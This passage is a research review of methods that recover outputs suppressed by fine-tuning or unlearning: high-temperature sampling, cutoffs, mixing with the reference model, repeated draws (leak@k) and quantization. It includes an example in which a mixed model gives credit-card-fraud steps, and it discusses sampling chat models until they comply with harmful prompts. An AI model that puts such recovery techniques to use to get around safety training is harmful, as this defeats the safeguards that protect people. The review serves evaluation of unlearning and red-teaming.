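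A test on programming problems found a similar peak, though at a surprisingly high temperature. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. The model solved 85.1% of problems at least once in 100 attempts at T = 0.8 and 91.0% at T = 2.6, but the rate dropped steeply near 3.0. Their standard setting includes top-p sampling at 0.95. If they kept it for the temperature tests, it may have removed enough unlikely tokens to prevent a drop at lower temperatures. They also didn't compare the model with its pretrained version, so the extra solutions may not be ones that fine-tuning had suppressed.

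The collapse comes at a much lower temperature in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and has the same ideal result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the trained model kept reusing the same doctor's name at T = 1. At T = 1.4 the stories varied more, but many contained strings that weren't words. On school and competition mathematics, raising the temperature a little helped with the hardest problems when the model had many attempts, but T = 1.2 did badly in nearly all tests. The poor results at T = 1.2 roughly match the arithmetic for answers several hundred tokens long.

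Sampling at a higher temperature can also match the variety of the training data without matching its content. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that OLMo, a language model with public training data, needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of the continuations in that data. At that setting, its text was less plausible than the real continuations, according to both a precision measure and a separate language model. A diversity score alone therefore can't show that a suppressed behaviour has come back.

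### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Ordinary samplers apply the temperature to one token at a time. A different procedure would raise the probability of each complete answer to the power $1/T$ and rescale all the results once. Karan and Du (2025) write in *Reasoning with Sampling* that people often wrongly assume the two are equivalent.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that they differ. Token-level tempering gives an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens the probability

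$$\frac{P(y)^{1/T}}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total that the sampler divides by at step $t$. Each $Z_t$ depends on the text so far, so different answers have different denominators. Whole-answer tempering divides every answer by the same constant.

Karan and Du illustrate the difference between token-level and whole-answer tempering at T = 0.5, where both sharpen the distribution. In their example, one opening token leads to a single answer with probability 0.40, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.25 each. Token-level tempering squares the openings' total probabilities, 0.40 and 0.50, so the second opening is more likely. Whole-answer tempering squares each answer's probability before adding them up, which gives 0.16 for the first opening and 0.125 for the second, so the first is more likely.

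The size of this gap depends on how varied the continuations are. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive it exactly. In going from token-level to whole-answer tempering, the odds of opening $a$ against opening $b$ change by a factor of

$$e^{(1 - 1/T)(H_a - H_b)}$$

where $H_a$ and $H_b$ are the Rényi entropies, of order $1/T$, of what follows each opening (a measure of how spread out the continuations are). They state the result for sharpening, but the algebra also holds above T = 1, where the sign of the exponent flips. Whole-answer tempering then favours openings that can continue in many ways.

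Whole-answer tempering could help a suppressed behaviour that has many wordings. Suppose a refusal always continues with the same sentence, while the suppressed opening has probability $10^{-6}$ and 10,000 equally likely continuations. If we ignore junk outputs, token-level tempering at T = 2 makes the behaviour appear about once in 1,000 draws. Whole-answer tempering at the same temperature raises each wording from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-5}$, so the behaviour appears about once in 11 draws.

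But gibberish can continue in far more ways than any sensible answer, so it should benefit even more from a higher temperature. Slocum and colleagues trained models with a separate bonus for entropy, whose theoretical optimum is a DPO model tempered at the level of whole answers. They raised the whole-answer temperature as high as 11 without getting mostly nonsense. One likely reason is that their training compared only real answers, so nothing in it pushed the model to make gibberish more probable, though a model that reached the theoretical optimum would not have this protection.

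Sampling from the whole-answer distribution without retraining is hard, because the correct probability for the next token depends on everything that could follow it. Tomihari and Sato show that adjusting next-token probabilities alone can't reproduce that distribution in general. Tempered samplers for text, which a later section covers, use extra computation to approximate the distribution.

### Why high temperature doesn't lead back to the reference model

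It is tempting to think of temperature as undoing fine-tuning, since fine-tuning sharpened the distribution and temperature flattens it. The optimum of KL-regularised training shows why this fails. That optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$, and tempering it gives

$$\pi_*(y)^{1/T} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\, e^{R(y)/(\beta T)}$$

A higher temperature weakens the reward's effect, which is what the searcher wants. But it also flattens the reference model's distribution, which contains all the information about what sensible text looks like. As $T$ grows, the result approaches a uniform distribution over all strings, nearly all of which are gibberish.

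To get back to the reference model, one has to weaken the reward and leave $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ alone. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that a geometric mixture of the two models does this:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_*(y)^{\lambda} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda R(y)/\beta}$$

The exponents on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ add up to 1, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps its full weight. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\lambda = 0$ gives the reference. A value in between gives the optimum for a stronger KL penalty, $\beta/\lambda$.

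The earlier two-outcome example shows how different the two routes are. The reference model showed the behaviour 10% of the time, its reward was lower by 1, and β was 0.1. Now add a trillion gibberish strings to the reference distribution, each with a probability of $10^{-20}$ and the same low reward as the behaviour:

| Distribution over whole answers | Behaviour | Gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- |
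| Fine-tuned model | 1 in 200,000 | negligible |
| Tempered, T = 2 | 1 in 760 | 41% |
| Tempered, T = 4 | 1 in 18 million | nearly 100% |
| Mixed, λ = 1/2 | 1 in 1,300 | negligible |
| Mixed, λ = 1/4 | 1 in 110 | negligible |
| Reference model, λ = 0 | 1 in 10 | negligible |

Setting T = 2 weakens the reward as much as setting λ = 1/2, and T = 4 weakens it as much as λ = 1/4. Raising the temperature recovers the behaviour slightly better at first, but as T increases further, it produces so much gibberish that the behaviour is lost.

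Computing the mixture over all possible answers is impractical, so Liu and colleagues approximate it token by token. Both models score each possible next token, and the sampler applies the softmax to $\lambda$ times the fine-tuned scores plus $1 - \lambda$ times the reference scores. In a test that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the approximation produced summaries similar in length to those from models retrained with the corresponding penalty. They also asked a pair of Zephyr 7B chat models how to make a fake credit card. The fine-tuned model advised against it. At $\lambda = 1/6$ the mixture expressed disapproval but gave a general overview, and at $\lambda = 0$ the reference model gave steps. This is a single example, but it shows a suppressed behaviour returning in readable text.

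The method runs two models, which doubles time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reduces this overhead when generating by training one model to imitate the mixture, though that training still needs both models. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the method to image generation, mixing a reference and a fine-tuned diffusion model at each denoising step. In every case the reference model supplies the missing probability, so the mixture's output is weak evidence of what the fine-tuned model still encodes.

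### Cutoffs that no number of draws can get past

Many samplers combine temperature with a rule that removes the least probable tokens. Besides top-p, these rules include top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and min-p, which keeps tokens whose probability is at least some fraction of the most probable token's. All three set the probability of every other token to zero. If they remove a token that the behaviour requires, the behaviour cannot appear, however many samples are drawn.

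But truncation also removes junk, so it can make high temperature much safer if the suppressed opening survives. Here is the first worked example again, with each rule applied after the temperature:

| Rule | Whole behaviour, T = 1.5 | Whole behaviour, T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cutoff | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in $10^{24}$ |
| Top-p 0.95 | never | practically never |
| Top-k 180 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
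| Min-p 0.1 | never | never |

At T = 1.5, the refusal alone has just over 95% of the probability, so top-p removes everything else. At T = 2, top-p keeps the suppressed opening, but also about 46,000 junk tokens. Top-k does well because the opening happens to be the second most probable token, so top-k always keeps it while removing nearly all the junk. Min-p at 0.1 removes the opening until T = 6, when its probability reaches a tenth of the refusal's.

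Real vocabularies don't separate so neatly into one useful rare token and many much rarer junk tokens, so top-k usually won't work this well. Also, if a program truncates before applying the temperature, no temperature can bring back a token that the cutoff removed.

In practice, cutoffs extend the usable range of temperatures. Slocum and colleagues tested temperatures up to 1.7 with top-p at 0.9, up to 2.5 with top-k at 180, and up to 4 with min-p at 0.1, because responses beyond those limits were nearly always nonsense. *p-less Sampling* (2025) shows that a cutoff can stop working suddenly. With two cutoff rules, a measure of diversity on a set of school science questions stayed at about 0.63 from T = 0.5 to T = 1, then jumped to 0.98 and 1.00 at T = 2. The paper links such spikes to worse reasoning. Min-p kept diversity lower at high temperatures.

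So anyone who doesn't find the behaviour at a high temperature should check the cutoff before concluding anything. In an experiment on unlearned models, described in the next section, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did.

### Negative results that stop at T = 1

Some published evidence against using temperature to recover suppressed behaviours comes from experiments that never tested a flattened distribution. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had language models answer survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the spread of their answers with that of real respondents. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B model's answers were 1.22 times as spread out as people's. After supervised instruction tuning, the ratio was 0.59.

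Ziaei then fine-tuned two models with DPO on survey data and varied their temperature, with 10,000 predictions at each setting:

| Model | Spread relative to people, T = 0 | Same, T = 1 | Predictions that differ from T = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 7.1% |

The spread changed by at most 0.03, and Ziaei concludes that raising the temperature doesn't recover what fine-tuning removed. But the only temperatures tested were 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The first three sharpen the model's distribution and the last leaves it unchanged. The experiment shows convincingly that sampling at these temperatures adds little variety over greedy decoding, but it doesn't show what happens above T = 1, as Ziaei acknowledges in the limitations section.

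High temperature would suit this task because each answer is a single number, so a junk token can't spoil any text after it. If every prompt had one alternative answer with a probability of 3.7%, T = 2 would raise that probability to about 16%. The spread of answers would then very likely grow, though not necessarily towards the answers real people gave.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) also tested no temperature above 1. It drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All ten fell into one cluster of similar wordings on 28.5% of questions at T = 1, 33.5% with top-p at 0.9, and 30.0% both with top-p at 0.95 and at T = 0.7. Even the increase to 33.5% is within the margin of error. The paper concludes that decoding can't undo the loss of variety, but every alternative it tried narrows the distribution, so none could have been expected to help.

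Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all randomness. A second greedy run of Ziaei's Qwen model gave different answers in 1.3% of cases. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, attribute such differences to details like batch size and rounding, and express them as an equivalent temperature. This noise mostly matters when two tokens are nearly tied, so it shouldn't help produce a token with a one-in-a-million probability.

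### Changing the weights instead

Several methods restore variety that raising the temperature doesn't, which suggests that the sampler is often the wrong thing to change. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) return a block of a fine-tuned model's layers to their pretrained weights. To choose the block, they ask the model for random digits and letters and look for the version that spreads its choices most evenly while still following the instructions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they restored layers 12 to 17.

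Across three model families, the hybrids' creative writing was on average 42.5% more diverse, with a 2.1% loss of quality. On questions with many right answers, they gave far more of the possible answers, and precision fell by only 1.8%. At every number of attempts from 1 to 64, they also did better on mathematics problems that the fine-tuned model had failed under greedy decoding. Restoring the same number of early layers instead changed little, and restoring the last layers sometimes damaged the output.

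Restoring layers kept its advantage over the fine-tuned model when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature of both models to 1.5. But they used min-p at 0.1 throughout, so any token with less than a tenth of the most likely token's probability stayed at zero unless the higher temperature lifted it above that threshold. Their comparison shows that restoring layers adds some benefit to raising the temperature under that cutoff, but not how much sampling without a cutoff could recover. Like geometric mixing, restoring layers also requires the pretrained weights.

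Fithian and colleagues use only the fine-tuned model. They ask it for several solutions to a problem, one at a time, each time showing it the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. Then they train it to give all of these solutions from the plain prompt. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts from 85.1% to 96.0%. The best temperature reached 91.0%, although the error ranges for 91.0% and 96.0% overlap. Training on independently drawn solutions added only 0.7 points. The model could evidently already write these other solutions when prompted differently.

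More variety doesn't necessarily bring back a behaviour that safety training suppressed. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned models with a loss designed to keep their outputs diverse. The models wrote more varied stories than under ordinary fine-tuning, but Qwen-3 and Phi-4, which had already been through safety training, didn't comply with malicious requests any more often.

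## Drawing many samples from unlearned language models

Drawing more answers at T = 1 avoids the gibberish that high temperatures produce, and takes only more computing time. Researchers have tried this mostly on unlearned models, whose answers can be checked against the facts they were meant to forget. They report high leak rates, but models that never learned the facts also produce many of the same answers by guessing.

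### How success grows with the number of draws

If each draw shows the behaviour independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ draws is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For a single question, the chance of failure, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially with $k$. Evaluators usually report an average over many questions, though, and each question has its own $p$. Suppose two sets of questions both have an average $p$ of one sixth. In the first set all questions are alike. In the second, $p$ has the density $0.2\,p^{-0.8}$, which puts a tenth of the questions below one in 100,000:

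| Draws | Answered at least once, all alike | Answered at least once, spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 40.3% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 54.3% |
| 128 | practically 100% | 65.2% |

In the second set, the easy questions yield a success within the first few draws. Later draws can only add successes on questions that almost never yield one, so the average rises slowly.

To see how slowly it creeps, write $f(p)$ for the density of $p$ over the questions. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, which is negligible unless $p$ is around $1/k$ or smaller. Only the shape of $f$ near zero therefore matters. If $f(p)$ is close to $C p^{b-1}$ there, substituting $z = kp$ gives the average failure rate:

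$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; C k^{-b} \int_0^\infty z^{b-1} e^{-z}\,dz \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) contains this derivation. In the example, $b$ is 0.2, so halving the failure rate takes 32 times as many draws.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so if the average follows a power law, the density must have this shape near zero. They tested this account on repeated attempts to solve 128 mathematics problems and to get chat models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. The chance of failure on each problem or prompt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over all of them usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every prompt within the sampling budget. Because it had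 no tail of nearly impossible prompts, its average success rate rose faster than a power law allows. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a theorem for this case, in which the density drops extremely fast near zero.

The average can therefore rise slowly even when many facts are easy to recover. It can also level off below 100% if a top-p cutoff removes a token that some answers need, because those questions then have $p = 0$.

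### One token can open the way to the rest

As with the door code, a long answer can be within reach of sampling if only one or two of its tokens are unlikely.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) describe one such case in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, using Pythia 12B, a model with public training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the original for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one and did not return to the original text. If it had chosen the correct token there, it would have reproduced the rest. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

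Nobody had tried to make that model forget the text. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, looked for the same pattern after unlearning. They asked a model 500 times what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. The answer it was meant to forget was £45.50. After the pound sign, the "4" had an average probability of 0.18. Further into the price, the right continuation had an average probability of 0.64 and then 0.86. These averages come from only two answers that leaked the price, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. There is also no comparison with a model that never read the article. In such a model, producing "£4" by chance should do little to make "5.50" more likely.

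### What greedy evaluation missed

In 2024, Scholten and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of greedy and sampled evaluation for unlearned models. They sampled 1,024 answers to each question, with top-p set to 0.9. One model they tested was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the right keyword.

Greedy decoding suggested that the unlearned information was gone. With sampling, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. For the bound to exceed 10%, roughly 80 of a question's 1,024 answers must contain a leak, so these questions leaked in about 8% of draws or more. At a rate of 8%, 28 draws give a 90% chance of at least one leak. Scholten and colleagues report no control for guessing, but guessing seems an unlikely explanation where the keyword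 is an invented name.

They also used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions on each. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on all the authors, then makes it unlearn some of them. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores had very different distributions over 1,024 sampled answers. Little of this difference showed in the averages. For two gradient-based methods, the average overlap between sampled answers and the right answer was about the same as under greedy decoding, but individual answers varied widely around that average.

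The same comparison on 100 harmful requests gave similar results for safety. In all three small models tested, sampled answers were more toxic on average than greedy ones.

To repair unlearning, Scholten and colleagues added a term to the NPO loss that penalises entropy on questions about the forgotten material. This concentrates probability on one answer, so sampling gives nearly the same result as greedy decoding. A second, weaker term raises entropy on other questions to keep their answers varied. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the probability of the most likely token, averaged across an answer, exceeded 0.9. With a strong enough penalty, the variety of answers about forgotten authors approached zero, while a measure of general usefulness fell only from 0.503 to 0.492.

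Reisizadeh and colleagues later tested the entropy penalty and found that it leaked slightly more than ordinary NPO. But they used a different model and a tenth of the original learning rate, so their version may have been undertrained.

### Measuring leakage over k draws

Reisizadeh and colleagues objected that averages hide what a user could get by asking repeatedly. Under greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO correctly answered 19% of the TOFU questions it was meant to forget. Sampling at T = 1 raised the overall rate only to 20.5%, because two shifts nearly cancelled out. The model now answered correctly in 10.7% of draws on the questions it had got wrong with greedy decoding, but in only 62.4% of draws on those it had got right.

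Their alternative, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ draws:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

Here $S_j$ scores how much answer $j$ reveals, from 0 to 1. If the score can only be 0 or 1, this is the success probability from above, $1-(1-p)^k$. One could estimate it by drawing $k$ answers and keeping the highest score, but the result would be noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw $n = 200$ answers per prompt, count the $c$ answers that leak, and compute

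$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible $k$-answer groups from the 200 that contain at least one leak. It is unbiased because each group is a fair sample of $k$ draws. For scores between 0 and 1, they apply the formula at every threshold and integrate the results.

The estimate is rough for any single question. At $k = 128$, a question scores 0.87 if two of its 200 samples leak and 0 if none do, but a question with a true leak rate of 1% would show no leaks about 13% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces this error. In 25 repetitions on one TOFU model, the standard deviation at $k = 128$ was under 0.007.

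The choice of score also matters. For a question about a fictitious novelist's genre, an answer that wrongly said "fantasy" scored 0.8 on word overlap because the rest of the sentence matched the correct answer. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore used a separate model to judge whether the answer implies the correct one. They found similar trends with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Their TOFU test covered 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. With T = 1 and no top-p cutoff, the results were:

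| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.655 | 0.764 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| **Retrained control** | **0.169** | **0.380** | **0.508** | **0.622** |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
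| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the answers to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest of the data. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, sets priorities between forgetting and keeping other skills. LoUK is another unlearning method. PMC repeatedly trains the model on its own preferred answers.

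RULE, the paper's own method, starts from an unlearned model, draws 20 answers to each forgotten question, and adds any leaking answers to the material to be forgotten. It then trains the model again, and repeats the cycle three times. This can catch paraphrases that a fixed list of answers misses. RULE scored 0.397 on the authors it was supposed to keep, slightly above the retrained control's 0.382 and well above PMC's 0.235.

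RULE did much worse on MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC news articles, than on TOFU. Its word-overlap scores rose from 0.15 at one draw to 0.68 at 128, compared with 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO. One likely reason is that on TOFU, RULE samples answers to the test questions during training, while for MUSE-News the researchers generated separate training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test.

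Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage stayed nearly flat as $k$ grew with top-p at 0.2, even at T = 1, but rose with no cutoff, even at T = 0.2. This is unsurprising, because a top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, which makes sampling almost greedy. At T = 0.2, a token that was half as likely as the most probable one at T = 1 becomes 1/32 as likely, but can still be sampled. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested no temperature above 1, so their results don't show whether top-p also matters more when a higher temperature flattens the distribution.

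### What the retrained control shows

The retrained control in the table was trained on the other 180 authors but not on the 400 answers. It still got 16.9% of those answers right on one draw and 62.2% within 128 draws. Its curve stays within four percentage points of the spread-out example at the start of this section, so the shape of a rising curve does not show that a model remembers anything.

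The guess rate is high partly because TOFU's authors resemble each other. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes the facts as "style-inferable". A retrained Phi-1.5 model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 on new questions it had never learned to answer. Learning the style of the benchmark's answers about 180 authors evidently makes the answers about the remaining 20 much more predictable.

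Scoring errors also accumulate over draws. If the scoring model wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in 200, 47% of questions with no real leak will appear to leak within 128 draws. Comparing against a control scored the same way removes much of this effect too, because the control is subject to similar errors.

NPO's 0.745 at 128 draws is therefore only 0.123 above what a model without the facts achieves. In other words, guessing could account for about 83% of its apparent leakage. A fairer measure is how much of the original model's lead over the control remains:

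| Method | Lead remaining, k = 1 | Lead remaining, k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | 77% | 81% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 65% | 54% |
| NPO | 31% | 47% |
| BLUR-NPO | none | none |

The control also changes the comparison between greedy and sampled evaluation. Greedy decoding gave 19.0% for NPO and 8.3% for the retrained model, while a single random draw gave 20.5% and 16.8%. The gap between the two models was almost three times as large under greedy decoding, so an evaluator who also tested a control could detect NPO's leak without sampling.

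The paper's examples from MUSE-News show the same problem. When asked which bus route will replace route 666, three unlearned models gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 draws, but so did the retrained model. The retrained model also gave the correct answer, 100 gigabytes, when asked how much data hackers had stolen from a Russian weapons-maker. Both answers are easy to guess, since 669 comes just after 666 and 100 is a round number.

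RULE scores far below the control, a model without the facts. On one draw, RULE gets 0.1% of the answers right and the control gets 16.9%. Unless a model refuses or writes nonsense, avoiding the right answer that consistently requires some information about what it is. Someone who noticed that a model offered every plausible genre except leadership books could infer that leadership books were the right answer.

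*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) includes a test for such traces. An outsider who sees only the model's text tries to distinguish questions about forgotten authors from the same questions with other invented names. The outsider does no better than chance with the retrained model, and an unlearned model should meet the same standard. A developer who wants the model to behave as if it had never learned the facts should therefore aim for the control's leak rate and be suspicious of a rate of zero.

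### Multiple-choice questions

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with four-option questions, and repeated guessing quickly defeats that format. A model that picks uniformly at random is right at least once within $k$ draws at these rates:

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right at least once | 25% | 44% | 68% | 90% | 99% |

No retrained model exists for WMDP, so researchers use chance as the target. For example, *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) sets it at 25%, but that is the right target only for a single draw. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of draws, $k$, for RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal signals. Accuracy would also rise for a model with no relevant knowledge if its answers varied between draws.

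A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge, either. The NPO model stayed at 26% for every $k$ and every sampling setting, but a model that always picks the same letter would also produce a flat curve, whatever else it had stored. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94.2% of the time. Its free-form answers were often gibberish, which the researchers interpret as over-forgetting.

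The probability that a guesser picks the right option at least once in $k$ draws is therefore between 25% and $1 - 0.75^k$, depending on how much its guesses vary. A better use of many samples is to count how often the model picks the right option on each question. A guesser averages 25% over a balanced test whether or not its choices vary, so a score reliably above 25% is evidence of knowledge.

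Free-form answers avoid the four-option problem. When a language model judged these answers, RMU's leakage rose with $k$ at T = 1 but hardly rose under near-greedy settings. However, the judge also gave partial credit for relevant facts that did not directly support the right answer. Without a control, it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from general biology knowledge.

### What survives of the claim that unlearned models do not forget

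*Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The TOFU results support this for GradDiff and both versions of NPO, which stay above the retrained control at every number of draws. The share of the original lead that NPO keeps also grows with more draws, so a single draw understates what is left. For BLUR-NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE, the averages don't show that anything remains.

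Averages can conceal leaks on particular questions, though. When asked about the field of one fictitious author's books, the retrained model gave "psychology" as its most revealing answer in 128 draws. BLUR-NPO produced the right answer, "leadership", even though its average leakage is below the control's. It may have pushed some easily guessed answers below the guess rate while leaving harder ones well above it. LoUK's curve may reflect something similar. It starts far below the control's but gains 0.122 between 64 and 128 draws, while the control's gains 0.057. At that pace, LoUK would soon overtake the control.

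The most informative questions are therefore those the control never answers correctly in 200 draws. If the unlearned model gets one of these right, that is strong evidence that it still has the fact. A correct answer is very weak evidence if the control often gets the question right too. Comparing results question by question would probably reveal more about BLUR-NPO than drawing another thousand samples for the average.

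A leak rate at or below the control's also doesn't show that the weights no longer encode the facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from a model's internal layers, using some of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. In one case, an NPO model answered "2004" to a question about a news story, while the decoder for a slightly earlier layer gave the correct "2005". A year is easy to guess to within one or two, so such evidence needs controls as well. Training the model against such decoders reduced leak@64 on TOFU by 82.7%, which suggests that some of the information the decoders read also contributed to the sampled leaks.

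When retraining is too expensive, researchers can add material to the training data whose chance level they know in advance. *Forget What Comes Next* uses a model that other researchers had trained on texts containing added random noise. The noise leaves a trace in the model's gradients, and the test statistic for that trace has a known distribution in any model not trained on the noise. The test needs access to the weights and doesn't involve sampling. A random eight-digit code, like the door code in the first section, would provide a similar baseline for sampling.

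### Memorised text, where guessing is rare

Long passages are much harder to guess than facts about invented authors. Hayes and colleagues call a text $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ draws from its opening reproduce the rest at least once with probability $p$ or more. If a single draw succeeds with probability $p_z$, the number of draws needed is

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

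Because the text is known, $p_z$ can be computed from its token probabilities in a single run, without drawing $n$ samples. In a check on 250 passages, the results from 1,000 real samples per passage agreed with the formula.

Their main test used 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in the training data of the Pythia models. They gave each model 50 tokens and looked for the next 50, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at T = 1:

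| Model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Most that sampling could extract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The ceiling probably reflects the cutoff, which rules out any email that needs a token outside the top 40.

As a control, they ran the 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 emails that were not in its training data. After 500,000 draws, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of having been reproduced, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Almost none of the unseen emails had even a 10% chance until the number of draws passed 50,000. The unseen emails came from a spam collection and may be more or less predictable than the training emails, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, 128 draws would produce almost no false alarms here, compared with false alarms on 62% of the questions in TOFU.

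Greedy decoding can also overstate what ordinary users would see. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, sampling needed more than 17 draws per email to match the greedy extraction rate with 50% probability, and more than 169 to match it with near certainty. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of draws.

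None of these models had been through unlearning, so the results concern memorised text in general. A developer can apply the same method to a suppressed passage by comparing its probability before and after unlearning. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) extends the method to whole books by sliding a window through the text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to language models that fill in tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. For these models, the probability of a passage is the product of each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

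### Sampling against other recovery methods

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sampling finds more unlearned information than two other methods that take little compute, using three models and six unlearning methods. One alternative, quantization, rounds the model's weights to 4-bit precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made. The other repeats key words from the question in the prompt. Sampling got five attempts per question at T = 0.8 and top-p 0.95, while the alternatives each got one greedy attempt.

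The recovery rate is the share of successfully suppressed answers that the model gives again. These are some of the results for direct questions:

| Model and unlearning method | Sampling, 5 tries | Quantization | Repeating key words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent | 42.4% | 85.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 49.2% | 82.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 73.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
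| Qwen3 14B, NPO | 29.8% | 82.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 32B, PALU | 30.3% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, attention shifting | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PALU flattens the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, and attention shifting reduces the model's attention to key words in the forgotten material. Quantization recovered the most in eight of the 18 combinations, sampling in six and repetition in three, and sampling and quantization tied in one.

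Quantization did best mainly against gradient ascent, NPO and a method that subtracts a learned direction from the weights, while sampling did best against methods that act on the opening tokens, attention or internal signals. A developer who tried only one of these tests could be badly misled. For example, attention shifting on Qwen3 32B would look perfect under quantization and almost useless under sampling.

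The comparison favours sampling, which gets five attempts per question while quantization gets one. If all suppressed questions were equally easy to recover, a 42.4% recovery rate in five attempts would mean about 10% per attempt, compared with 85.7% for a single quantized answer. Guessing also raises the sampling rate, because many of the questions have few plausible answers. Five independent random guesses among six continents include the right one 60% of the time. Without a retrained control, the sampling column probably overstates how much the models still encode.

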